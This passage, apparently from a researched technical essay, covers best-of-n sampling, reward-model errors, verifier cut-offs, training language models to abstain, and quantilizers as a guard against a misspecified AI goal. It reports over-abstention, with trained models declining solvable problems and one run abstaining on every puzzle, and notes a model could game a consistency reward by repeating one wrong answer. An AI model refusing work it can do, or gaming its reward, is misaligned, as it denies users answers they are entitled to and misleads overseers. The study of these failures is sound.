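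On hard prompts, scoring errors make best-of-$n$ more likely to accept a bad draft as $n$ grows. Suppose that no draft is acceptable and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above zero by mistake. A single draft scores above zero 5 per cent of the time, but the best of 32 does so 81 per cent of the time. Rho and Lee prove that false acceptances rise with $n$ on such prompts. If the number of good drafts is fixed, adding a bad one can only create another chance of selecting a bad draft by mistake.

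The results table lets us separate the two faults. Plain best-of-32 has no cut-off, so it would return all of its winners, including 387 unacceptable answers. The reward model correctly scored 177 of these below zero, so a cut-off at zero would reject them. The other 210 would still pass because of scoring errors. Raising the cut-off reduces those to 63.

Plain best-of-n returned the 177 bad answers because it has no threshold. The reward model had scored them below zero, but best-of-n uses scores only to rank candidates. The complaint that best-of-n returns the least bad candidate is strictly true only of these answers. A cutoff at zero would not have rejected the other 210, because the reward model had scored them as good.

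Plain best-of-n may well have returned fewer bad answers at 32 drafts than at 1, even though false acceptances doubled. A single bad draft that scores below zero doesn't count as a false acceptance, although a system without a threshold would return it. With 32 drafts, the winning score is nearly always above zero, so a bad winner is more likely to be counted than a single bad draft.

### How errors grow with the number of drafts

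Scoring errors can also do harm on easier prompts. Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C correctly in the running example but gives 3 to D, a dangerous answer whose true value is −1. The average true value of the winner is 0.55 with one draft and peaks at 0.97 with four. It then falls to 0.48 with thirteen drafts and −0.42 with 32, while the average reward rises throughout. At first the extra drafts mostly replace A with B and C, and later they mostly replace B and C with D.

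Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this pattern is general. They measure best-of-n's shortfall, meaning how much lower its expected true reward is than that of some better model chosen for comparison. If $n$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} \;+\; \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

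Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers. $C$ measures how badly the reference model covers the better model's answers, and is large when the reference model rarely gives them. The first term shrinks with more drafts, because a good answer is more likely to be among them, while the second term grows.

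The second term comes from the cap on how much likelier an answer can become. The reward model may be accurate on typical answers but very wrong about a few rare ones that add little to its average error. Best-of-n can make those answers up to $n$ times likelier, so the average error on the winning answer can grow by a factor of $n$ before the square root is taken. This is the same cap that protected best-of-n from answer E, and it rises with every additional draft. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows this fast, so the second term is not just an artefact of the proof.

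In their experiments, the effect of best-of-n depended heavily on the reward model. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote 8,192 drafts for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Best-of-n was 5.6 per cent less accurate than a single answer with the weakest of four reward models, but 12 and 13 per cent more accurate with the two strongest. A very large number of drafts is therefore not harmful in itself. On MATH, a harder set of problems, best-of-n was no worse than a single answer with any of the four reward models.

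*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate distributions. As the number of drafts grows, the winner comes from further up the range of scores, so the outcome depends on which kind of answer more often gets an extremely high score. This contest is called *tail competition*. A reward model can separate correct from incorrect answers well on average and still give extremely high scores more often to incorrect ones.

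Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that does not get worse as drafts are added. It computes a cut-off $\lambda$ from the drafts' rewards, rejects any draft below $\lambda$, and accepts the others with a probability proportional to how far their reward exceeds it. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, this turned the 5.6 per cent loss into a gain of 0.9 per cent, within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, the method did slightly worse than best-of-n.

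The shift test shows that a rule that rejects everything below a cut-off can be purely relative, even though it resembles satisficing. In the running example, with the method's penalty setting at 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the target distribution assigns probabilities of 0 per cent to A, 30 per cent to B, 45 per cent to C and 25 per cent to D. If every reward falls by 10, $\lambda$ also falls by 10 and the percentages stay the same. The cut-off protects against the reward model's errors, but it does not depend on whether B, C or D is good enough. The method returns a draft even if it accepts none of them.

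### Taking the first draft that passes

Other work from 2026 drops the ranking altogether. A *verifier*, which may be a set of tests, a second language model or a reward model with a cut-off, accepts or rejects each draft, and the system returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none within the budget, the system can decline to answer, as a decision of the code around the model. (Training a model to decline by itself is a separate matter.)

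*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that the first accepted attempt is wrong with probability $b/(a+b)$, however many attempts are allowed, where $a$ is the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted and $b$ the chance that it is wrong and accepted. This is an advantage over best-of-n, which selects the highest score and therefore favors answers whose scores are far too high. If a system accepts the first answer above a cut-off, a bad answer mistakenly scored 20 is no more likely to be chosen than one that barely passes.

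The ratio can still be very poor. Suppose again that one draft in fifty is acceptable, and that the verifier accepts 95 per cent of acceptable drafts and 5 per cent of unacceptable ones. Then $a$ is 0.019 and $b$ is 0.049, so 72 per cent of accepted answers are unacceptable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) splits the overall success rate into the probability that the verifier accepts something and the probability that an accepted answer is correct. The table applies that formula to this prompt with a budget of 32 drafts.

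| System | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 with perfect ranking | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| First accepted draft; verifier passes 5% of bad drafts | 25% | 64% | 11% |
| First accepted draft; verifier passes 0.1% of bad drafts | 45% | 2% | 52% |

The second system gives more bad answers than a threshold-free best-of-n with a perfect ranking, even though it has a threshold and can decline to answer. It turns most of the failed batches into refusals only when the verifier almost never passes a bad draft. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the two kinds of error in similar terms. Wrongly accepted answers limit reliability no matter how many drafts the system samples. If no answers are wrongly accepted, wrongly rejected answers only mean that the system needs more drafts.

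Running the verifier again helps only to a limited extent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that a verifier that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and that other verifiers tend to make the same mistake. If most wrong answers can mislead most verifiers, a majority vote of verifiers accepts more wrong answers than a single verifier would.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) comes closest to an independent check of the worry about hard prompts. It grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed the verifier, then had human experts re-examine a sample of the passing answers. The share of passing answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, and language-model judges underestimated that share. The rise is compatible with $b/(a+b)$ being fixed for a single prompt, because correct answers are usually rare on problems that take many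 attempts, and $b/(a+b)$ is high on those problems.

Automatic tests can also be too easy to pass. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models kept trying until an answer passed a set of public checks. Of the accepted answers, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from the other failed the final tests. None of the 95 answers that the public checks rejected passed the final tests, so the only errors observed were wrong answers being accepted. The checks accepted wrong answers on the first attempt in 17 of 54 cases for one model and 9 of 49 for the other, and because the models stopped once an answer was accepted, they never got a second attempt at those tasks.

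Developers with labelled examples can choose a cut-off to meet a target error rate. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) turns existing reward models into verifiers by setting the cut-off so that only a chosen share of known wrong answers would pass. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) and *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) choose cut-offs with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. The guarantee assumes that new prompts resemble the labelled ones, and it covers only the average over prompts, so a system can meet its target while doing badly on the hardest prompts. The system may also not be useful, because the second paper warns that it may abstain far more than it needs to if the score underlying the cut-off is poor.

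A threshold matters more when the model fails more often. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) used best-of-5 to select reasoning for training a recommendation model, and discarded a case if none of its five candidates had a positive score. This happened in only 2.4 to 3.2 per cent of cases, and most of the benefit came from ranking the candidates. Rho and Lee similarly concede that an ordinary pairwise reward model may be enough if labellers hardly ever use their method's reject-all option.

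## Abstention as one of the possible answers

With verifiers and cut-offs, the code around the model determines whether to decline. But the model can also write "I don't know" itself. Like any other answer, this text has a probability under the reference model, and a developer can give it a reward. Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized training then treat it as one more candidate, so a method that only compares answers can still decline.

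Suppose "I don't know" has a fixed reward of $t$ and is always among the candidates. A system that returns the highest-scoring candidate will then give a real answer only if that answer scores at least $t$, like the café customer who orders the best dish if it scores at least 5. If $t$ is set to the lowest score that counts as good enough, the output is the same as if the method applied that threshold itself. This holds even if Premise 3 of the charge is correct that a method using only comparisons has no notion of good enough.

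### A hard prompt with a way out

Suppose the reference model responds to a prompt with one of two wrong answers 98 per cent of the time and abstains the other 2 per cent, and that abstention has the highest reward.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | Best-of-4 | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse wrong answer | 0.60 | −3 | 29% | 5% | 13% | under 0.1% |
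| Milder wrong answer | 0.38 | −2 | 51% | 24% | 79% | 52% |
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0 | 20% | 70% | 8% | 48% |

Best-of-n abstains whenever at least one draft is an abstention, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. If the model could not abstain, best-of-32 would return the milder wrong answer almost every time.

Lowering all three rewards by 10 changes none of these percentages. But if the reward for abstaining stays at 0 and the rewards for the other two answers rise by 5, to 2 and 3, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ abstains about 0.2 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, and best-of-32 almost never abstains. Someone who varied only the rewards for the other two answers would conclude that the system has a threshold at zero. This apparent threshold disappears when the reward for abstaining shifts by the same amount as the others, as it did in the example of the café customer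 who could also go home.

In the KL-regularized optimum the threshold is also blurred, and it moves with the reference probabilities. By the log-odds formula, an answer stays more likely than abstention until its reward falls below abstention's by

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{abstain})}.$$

The worse wrong answer starts out 30 times as likely as abstention, so at $\beta = 1$ it can score up to 3.4 points less than abstention and still be the more common output. At $\beta = 0.5$ this limit falls to 1.7 points, and abstention becomes more common than the wrong answer.

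These abstention rates depend strongly on how often the reference model abstains. If the reference rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.03 per cent and the rewards stay the same, the optimum abstains only 0.4 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 3.4 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$, while best-of-32 abstains about 1 per cent of the time. A reference rate of 0.03 per cent is realistic, since one of the experiments below measured that rate for a small model on mathematics problems, even though the prompt invited the model to abstain.

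Abstention also needs a reward. If labellers compare "I don't know" with real answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry fit scores it on the same scale as those answers. Rho and Lee's reject-all option does much the same, although it is not one of the responses being compared. Scoring abstention this way helps only if labellers prefer an honest abstention to a fluent mistake. If they find it unhelpful and rank it last, it will be among the candidates but never be selected.

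### From three rewards to a confidence threshold

Most experiments avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and fixing three rewards by hand: 1 for a correct answer, $-w$ for a wrong one and $a$ for abstaining. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p - (1-p)w$ on average. Answering is better than abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,w > a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{a + w}{1 + w}.$$

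| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 65% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 91% |

The threshold is the relative position of the abstention reward between the rewards for wrong and correct answers, so adding a constant to all three rewards, or doubling them, doesn't change it. A developer can therefore set a strict standard for answering without giving any reward an absolute meaning.

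The first row of the table is ordinary pass/fail grading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The expected score of a guess is its probability of being right, which is above zero for at least one guess, while an abstention always scores zero. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 1–10 rubric under which an admission of ignorance may still score below a passable answer containing made-up facts.

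From this Kalai and colleagues argue that models go on inventing facts because developers tune them to do well on such tests. They propose that benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, which by the formula above makes $t$ the threshold. A target of 90 per cent needs a penalty of 9. (For 75 per cent the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

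Stating a penalty for wrong answers is not enough to make a model abstain if its training never included one. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that abstaining would lose them none. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is 99 per cent sure. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time at every penalty, and their error rates stayed about the same. At the higher penalties, their expected scores fell below zero, the score of a system that always abstains.

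### Why a model would learn to abstain at all

The threshold formula takes $p$, the chance of being right, as given. But the training reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on anyone's confidence, and this changes the KL-regularized optimum in an odd way.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly one time in a hundred, abstains two times in a hundred and is otherwise wrong, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact optimum gives the correct answer about 11,000 times as often as it abstains, even though the reference model's chance of being right is far below the 50 per cent needed for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. This happens because the formula for the optimum uses each answer's true reward, which amounts to knowing in advance which answers are correct. With a small enough $\beta$, the optimum abstains on a prompt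 only if the reference model gives correct answers negligible probability.

A trained model has no answer key for a new question, and it treats questions it can't tell apart the same way. If its best guess is right on 30 out of 100 such questions, guessing on all of them earns 30 − 70 = −40 points and abstaining on all of them earns 0, so training favours abstention. If the model could identify those 30 questions in advance, it would answer them, abstain on the rest and earn 30. The model therefore learns to abstain because it can't fully predict which of its guesses will be right, and abstention is useful only to the extent that it can predict this.

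There is good evidence that models' confidence affects whether they abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models a thousand factual questions with four options each, and measured how much probability each model put on its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted which questions a model would decline, with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of alternatives such as the question's topic. To test whether the relationship was causal, they altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity by adding a pattern that distinguishes confident from unconfident answers. The model abstained less when they strengthened the pattern and more when they reversed it.

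Models also abstained as instructed when Kumaran and colleagues told them to answer only above a stated confidence. This seems to conflict with the indifference to penalties that Mohamadi and colleagues found, but the tasks differed considerably. Kumaran's prompts told the model to choose an answer, rate its confidence and compare the rating with the threshold, whereas Mohamadi's left the model to work out what a penalty of 25 implies. The free-choice prompt in Kumaran's study also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Even so, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4 per cent of questions and was excluded from the analysis.

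Another clue to correctness is whether a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) builds a reward from this. The model samples ten answers to a question, each tagged "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as an abstention. A second model then groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns the confidence reward if it is tagged "sure" and at least five of the ten agree with it, or if it is tagged "unsure" and fewer than five do. Because a model can repeat the same mistake ten times, it could earn this reward by settling on one wrong answer. An and Xu add a separate reward for correctness to discourage that.

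### Rewarding abstention in training

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the 50 per cent scheme in *TruthRL*. They used GRPO to train two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-valued reward that also gave −1 to abstentions, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at zero, as pass/fail grading does.

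In GRPO, if a group holds only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-valued reward gives every member the same score and therefore no signal, while the three-valued reward encourages the abstentions. With $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong answers in a group of $G$, the mean three-valued reward is $(n_c - n_w)/G$, so an abstention scores above the mean whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Training can therefore encourage abstention even in a group with a correct answer, although Wei and colleagues describe any such group as discouraging it. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantages are about +2.12, −0.71 and +0.71, so training encourages both the correct answer and the abstentions, but the correct answer three times as strongly. If correct answers come to outnumber wrong ones as a result, the mean rises above zero and training starts to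 discourage abstention. In the experiment, abstention became rarer over training in groups that contained a correct answer and more common in groups that contained none.

On CRAG, a set of factual questions, and with retrieved documents to consult, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave these results:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
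| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued, abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-valued, abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-valued, abstaining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training on the two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about pass/fail grading. Compared with the two-valued reward, the standard three-valued reward removed about five wrong answers for every correct answer lost. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained on the three-valued reward abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while the model trained on the two-valued reward got nearly all of them wrong.

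The last three rows correspond to thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so roughly 63 per cent of the answers given up were right. This is as expected if the model was now declining questions on which its chance of being right lay between the two thresholds. The step from 25 to 50 fits less well, because only about 13 per cent of the answers given up were right. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That score also counts an abstention as 0, which gave this reward an advantage.

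*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the abstention reward more widely, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Wrong answers again received a reward of −1. The test set had about a hundred questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
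|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The thresholds explain most of this table. With four real options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so at a reward of −0.5 guessing does no worse on average than abstaining, and neither model abstained. Granite, an IBM model, got 47 per cent of the questions right when it had to answer. It answered nearly every question while the threshold was below that figure and abstained on most once the threshold passed it. A model that could not tell its good answers from its bad ones would switch from always answering to always abstaining at that point. Granite came close to this, though the few answers it still gave at a reward of 0 were mostly right. Qwen, which was right 67 per cent of the time,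 changed more gradually.

### When the model never tries abstaining

In the same study, Granite abstained 0.03 per cent of the time on open-ended mathematics problems before training, despite a prompt telling it to answer only if certain. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, it abstained on none of the test problems. Training samples a group of eight answers per prompt. At the initial reference probability, only about one group in 400 contains an abstention, and abstention cannot get an advantage in a group where it does not appear.

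The penalty for mistakes has almost no effect unless the group includes an abstention to compare them with. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points this out for a reward of $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at $\tau$. If every sampled response is a real answer, raising $\tau$ lowers all the rewards by the same amount and leaves the group-relative advantages unchanged. With rewards of 1 and $-w$, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect, so a group of right and wrong answers gets identical advantages whether the penalty is 1 or 100.

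One remedy is to train the model on examples of abstention before applying the reward. Jha and colleagues did this by replacing the answers to a random 30 per cent of the training questions with "I don't know". The model then abstained on 39 per cent of the mathematics problems. It gave fewer wrong answers than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone (26 per cent compared with 34), but also far fewer correct ones (35 per cent compared with 66). Replacing the answers to questions that the model had got wrong instead worked no better. At an abstention reward of 0, that version abstained on 96 per cent of the problems, although the original model could solve about half of them.

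### Too much abstention

Supervised methods often make a model decline questions it could answer when those questions are unlike its training data. R-Tuning, a common baseline, relabels the questions a model can't answer as "I don't know" and trains on the result. In An and Xu's experiments with Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning did better than their own confidence reward on the dataset used for training, by a measure combining right answers kept and wrong answers avoided. But on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions not used to train either model, R-Tuning reduced correct answers from 68 per cent to 26, while the confidence reward reduced them only to 62. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with R-Tuning on factual questions declined 91 per cent of school mathematics problems, most of which it had solved before. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined under 3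 per cent.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain too often if the penalty for wrong answers is large. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with a reward of 0 for abstaining and penalties from 0 to 20 for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model answered about 15 per cent of puzzles wrongly and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it answered fewer than 2 per cent wrongly, and it abstained on roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

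That last result reflects a training run that got stuck, not the correct response to a threshold of 95 per cent. Abstaining on everything earns 0, whereas the model trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99 per cent of the time when it answered and would have earned 0.559 points per puzzle under the harsher rule. The run probably got stuck because a heavy penalty makes abstention look best everywhere early on, while most attempts fail. Once every sample in every group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero, and training no longer pushes the model to answer. The run with a penalty of 10 nearly got stuck too. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles reached 97 per cent around step 80, then fell to 10 per cent by step 300.

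The trade-off was milder for a larger Qwen model on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34 per cent. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to get all these behaviours from one model by stating the penalty in the prompt during training. That model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models. The average penalty during training mostly determined how often it abstained.

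When a model abstains, the system can ask again. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 answered 77.5 per cent correctly on the first try and abstained on 19.5 per cent. Re-asking up to 64 times whenever it abstained raised correct answers to 92.5 per cent and nearly eliminated abstention. About four in five of the extra answers were right, a lower rate than among the answers it gave on the first try. Passing each declined puzzle to a model trained with a smaller penalty raised correct answers to 88.1 per cent, with 2.2 queries on average.

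*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent over-abstention by adjusting the incentive to abstain for each question. It adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of every abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers among the attempts in a group. Abstaining gets a bonus of 1 if all attempts fail and a penalty of 1 if all succeed. The adjustment changes sign at $\hat p = 0.5$, so it strengthens the incentive to abstain below the three-valued reward's fixed 50 per cent threshold and the incentive to answer above it. This leaves the threshold in place, although Pan and colleagues present the adjustment as replacing it.

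The bonus is added after the advantages are computed because including it in the reward raised the group's mean on hard questions, which lowered the advantage of the rare correct answers. With the bonus in the reward, average accuracy fell from 67.1 to 66.3 per cent. Adding it afterwards left accuracy about the same and beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 test sets, which is barely more than half and comes from a single training run. Many of the test questions are unanswerable by anyone because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Abstaining is the right answer to those, and a model can learn to recognize them without any measure of its own knowledge.

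### Training the model or filtering its answers

Terven and colleagues (October 2026) compared trained abstention with an external filter on the same model, Qwen3-14B. They trained the model to abstain using reinforcement learning with a reward based on $\tau$, running four variants with three random seeds each. For the filter, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate scorer to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. They calibrated these estimates on held-out questions, and the system showed an answer only if its estimate exceeded $\tau$. The table averages results for thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent, which they had not used in the reinforcement learning. A system that always abstains scores 0.

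| Method | TriviaQA: score | Questions answered | Wrong among those | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold stated in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Untrained model's own confidence, calibrated | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Trained scorer, calibrated | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

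On TriviaQA, the scorer answered more questions on average than the calibrated-confidence baseline, in which the untrained model is asked how likely its answer is to be correct and its reply is calibrated. A smaller share of the scorer's answers were wrong, and its score was higher for each of the three seeds. The reinforcement-learning variants differed too erratically to show which design is better. All of them abstained far more than the untrained model, so the reward clearly had an effect. None matched the baseline's average score on TriviaQA, but the best variant scored slightly higher than the baseline on NQ-Open.

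This comparison is too limited to judge reinforcement learning in general, because each run used 504 questions while the scorer had 2,000. Terven and colleagues also graded by exact match, which rejects some correct answers. One of them reviewed 150 responses with a language model's help and found that 40 the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting those grades left the scorer's lead on TriviaQA almost unchanged.

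On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, every method scored below zero. The scorer still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did. But Terven and colleagues had calibrated its estimates on TriviaQA, and at a threshold of 65 per cent, only 54 per cent of the answers it let through were correct. The reward scheme specified the standard exactly, but the system missed it because its estimate of $p$ was wrong.

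## How far quantilizers, stopping rules and soft policies resemble satisficing

A method that only compares answers can behave as if it had an acceptability threshold when "I don't know" is among the candidates. Other rules can resemble satisficing without such an answer, because they accept less than the best answer or stop at the first one that passes a cut-off. These rules directly test premise 4 of the charge, which in its narrower form is that a chooser that ranks its options and has no notion of "good enough" is a maximizer.

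### Four rules on the same answers

The table below applies four rules to the running example. The first two are best-of-4 and the KL-regularized optimum at $\beta = 1$. The third is a *quantilizer*, which samples from the reference distribution restricted to its top fraction $q$ by reward. With $q = 0.2$, it samples only from C and D, which together make up the top 20 per cent of the reference model's probability. The fourth is a satisficer with an acceptability threshold of 1. It draws answers from the reference model until one reaches the threshold, which takes two draws on average, and returns that answer.

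The last three columns repeat the tests from the café menu. When D disappears, the other reference probabilities grow in proportion. The new answer has a reward of 4 and a reference probability of 0.05, and the other answers' probabilities shrink in proportion. The numbers are rounded percentages.

| Rule | Original rewards | Every reward 2 lower | D unavailable | Better answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
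| Best-of-4 | A 6, B 35, C 40, D 19 | Same | A 8, B 43, C 50 | A 5, B 28, C 33, D 15, new 19 |
| KL-regularized optimum, $\beta = 1$ | A 15, B 24, C 32, D 29 | Same | A 21, B 34, C 46 | A 8, B 13, C 18, D 16, new 46 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.2$ | C 75, D 25 | Same | B 21, C 79 | C 51, D 24, new 25 |
| Satisficer, threshold 1 | B 60, C 30, D 10 | D 100 | B 67, C 33 | B 54, C 27, D 9, new 10 |

Only the satisficer responds to the shift. Once the rewards are −2, −1, 0 and 1, it accepts only D and needs 20 draws on average to find it. If every reward falls by 1 instead of 2, both C and D still pass, and the satisficer gives them 75 and 25 per cent of the time, as the quantilizer does, so the two rules can't be told apart from their answers to that one prompt. If every reward falls by 4, no answer passes, and the satisficer keeps drawing forever unless the system has a budget and a way to decline,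 as in Rho and Lee's loop.

Removing D shows that the quantilizer's treatment of an option depends on which others are available. It never selects B while D is available, but without D, B moves into the top fifth and is selected 21 per cent of the time, although its reward hasn't changed. If C and B are also removed, the quantilizer, best-of-4 and the KL-regularized optimum all return A every time, whereas the satisficer never accepts it.

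The quantilizer and the satisficer both sample from a *truncated reference distribution*, which keeps the reference model's odds among the answers above a cut-off and removes everything below it:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p} \ \text{ if } r(y) \ge t, \qquad \pi(y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $p$ is the reference model's total probability of reaching the cut-off $t$. The satisficer fixes $t$ and accepts whatever $p$ the prompt produces. The quantilizer fixes $p$ at $q$ and moves $t$ to fit. (If an answer straddles the edge of the top fraction, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.)

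With a pass/fail reward and a small $\beta$, the KL-regularized optimum comes close to the same distribution, Dymetman's filtered model. It stops resembling the satisficer when every answer fails, because the optimum is then the reference model, whereas the satisficer continues searching.

Even the narrower version of premise 4 fails on this evidence. The quantilizer selects entirely by ranking and uses no threshold for "good enough", yet it returns C three times as often as D. The KL-regularized optimum at $\beta = 1$ doesn't maximize reward either, and best-of-4 maximizes it only over its four drafts.

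### Taylor's quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a way to get useful work from a powerful AI system whose goal leaves something out. Her example, in the abstract quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a system told to win money on the stock market, with nothing in its goal about avoiding a crash. A maximizer might cause a crash, whereas a quantilizer would choose at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution over actions, such as one weighted by how likely a person is to perform them. It can do better than a person usually does, but rarely does things a person would almost never do.

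For a language model, the reference model can serve as the quantilizer's base distribution. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a generative model conditioned on a suitable event, in this case that the answer lands in the top fraction. A developer can approximate this by drawing 100 answers and returning one of the best 20 at random. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* still describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

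Taylor's guarantee concerns harms that the reward doesn't measure. Let $c(y) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of answer $y$. Truncation makes no answer more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, so

$$\sum_y \pi_q(y)\, c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, c(y).$$

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the reference model, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. This guarantee holds for every nonnegative cost function, including ones nobody has thought of. In the running example, suppose that D does 100 units of hidden damage. The expected damage is then 5 for the reference model, 25 (five times as much) for the quantilizer, and 100 for a rule that always returns D.

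Best-of-$n$ has a guarantee of the same form. It makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference model, so its expected hidden cost is at most $n$ times the reference model's. Best-of-5 and the 0.2-quantilizer therefore share a bound of 5, but the quantilizer has a higher average reward, 2.25 in the example against 1.87 for best-of-5. Taylor proved that no rule with the same bound on every hidden cost has a higher expected reward than the quantilizer. If no answer may become more than five times as likely, expected reward is highest when the best answers are raised to that limit, starting from the top, until the probabilities sum to one. Best-of-5 gets less reward because it leaves some of that probability on middling answers.

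Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019), a forum post that restates these results, shows that the guarantee depends on the rule being random. A rule that adds a bonus for typical actions to the reward and then picks the highest total puts all its probability on one action, where the hidden cost may be concentrated. The same objection applies to strictly maximizing $r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the KL-regularized objective without its bonus for randomness. Taylor's theorem gives a reason to randomize even without wanting variety, provided that the reward may be missing something, whereas Christiano thought the best action was not random.

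### Choosing the fraction

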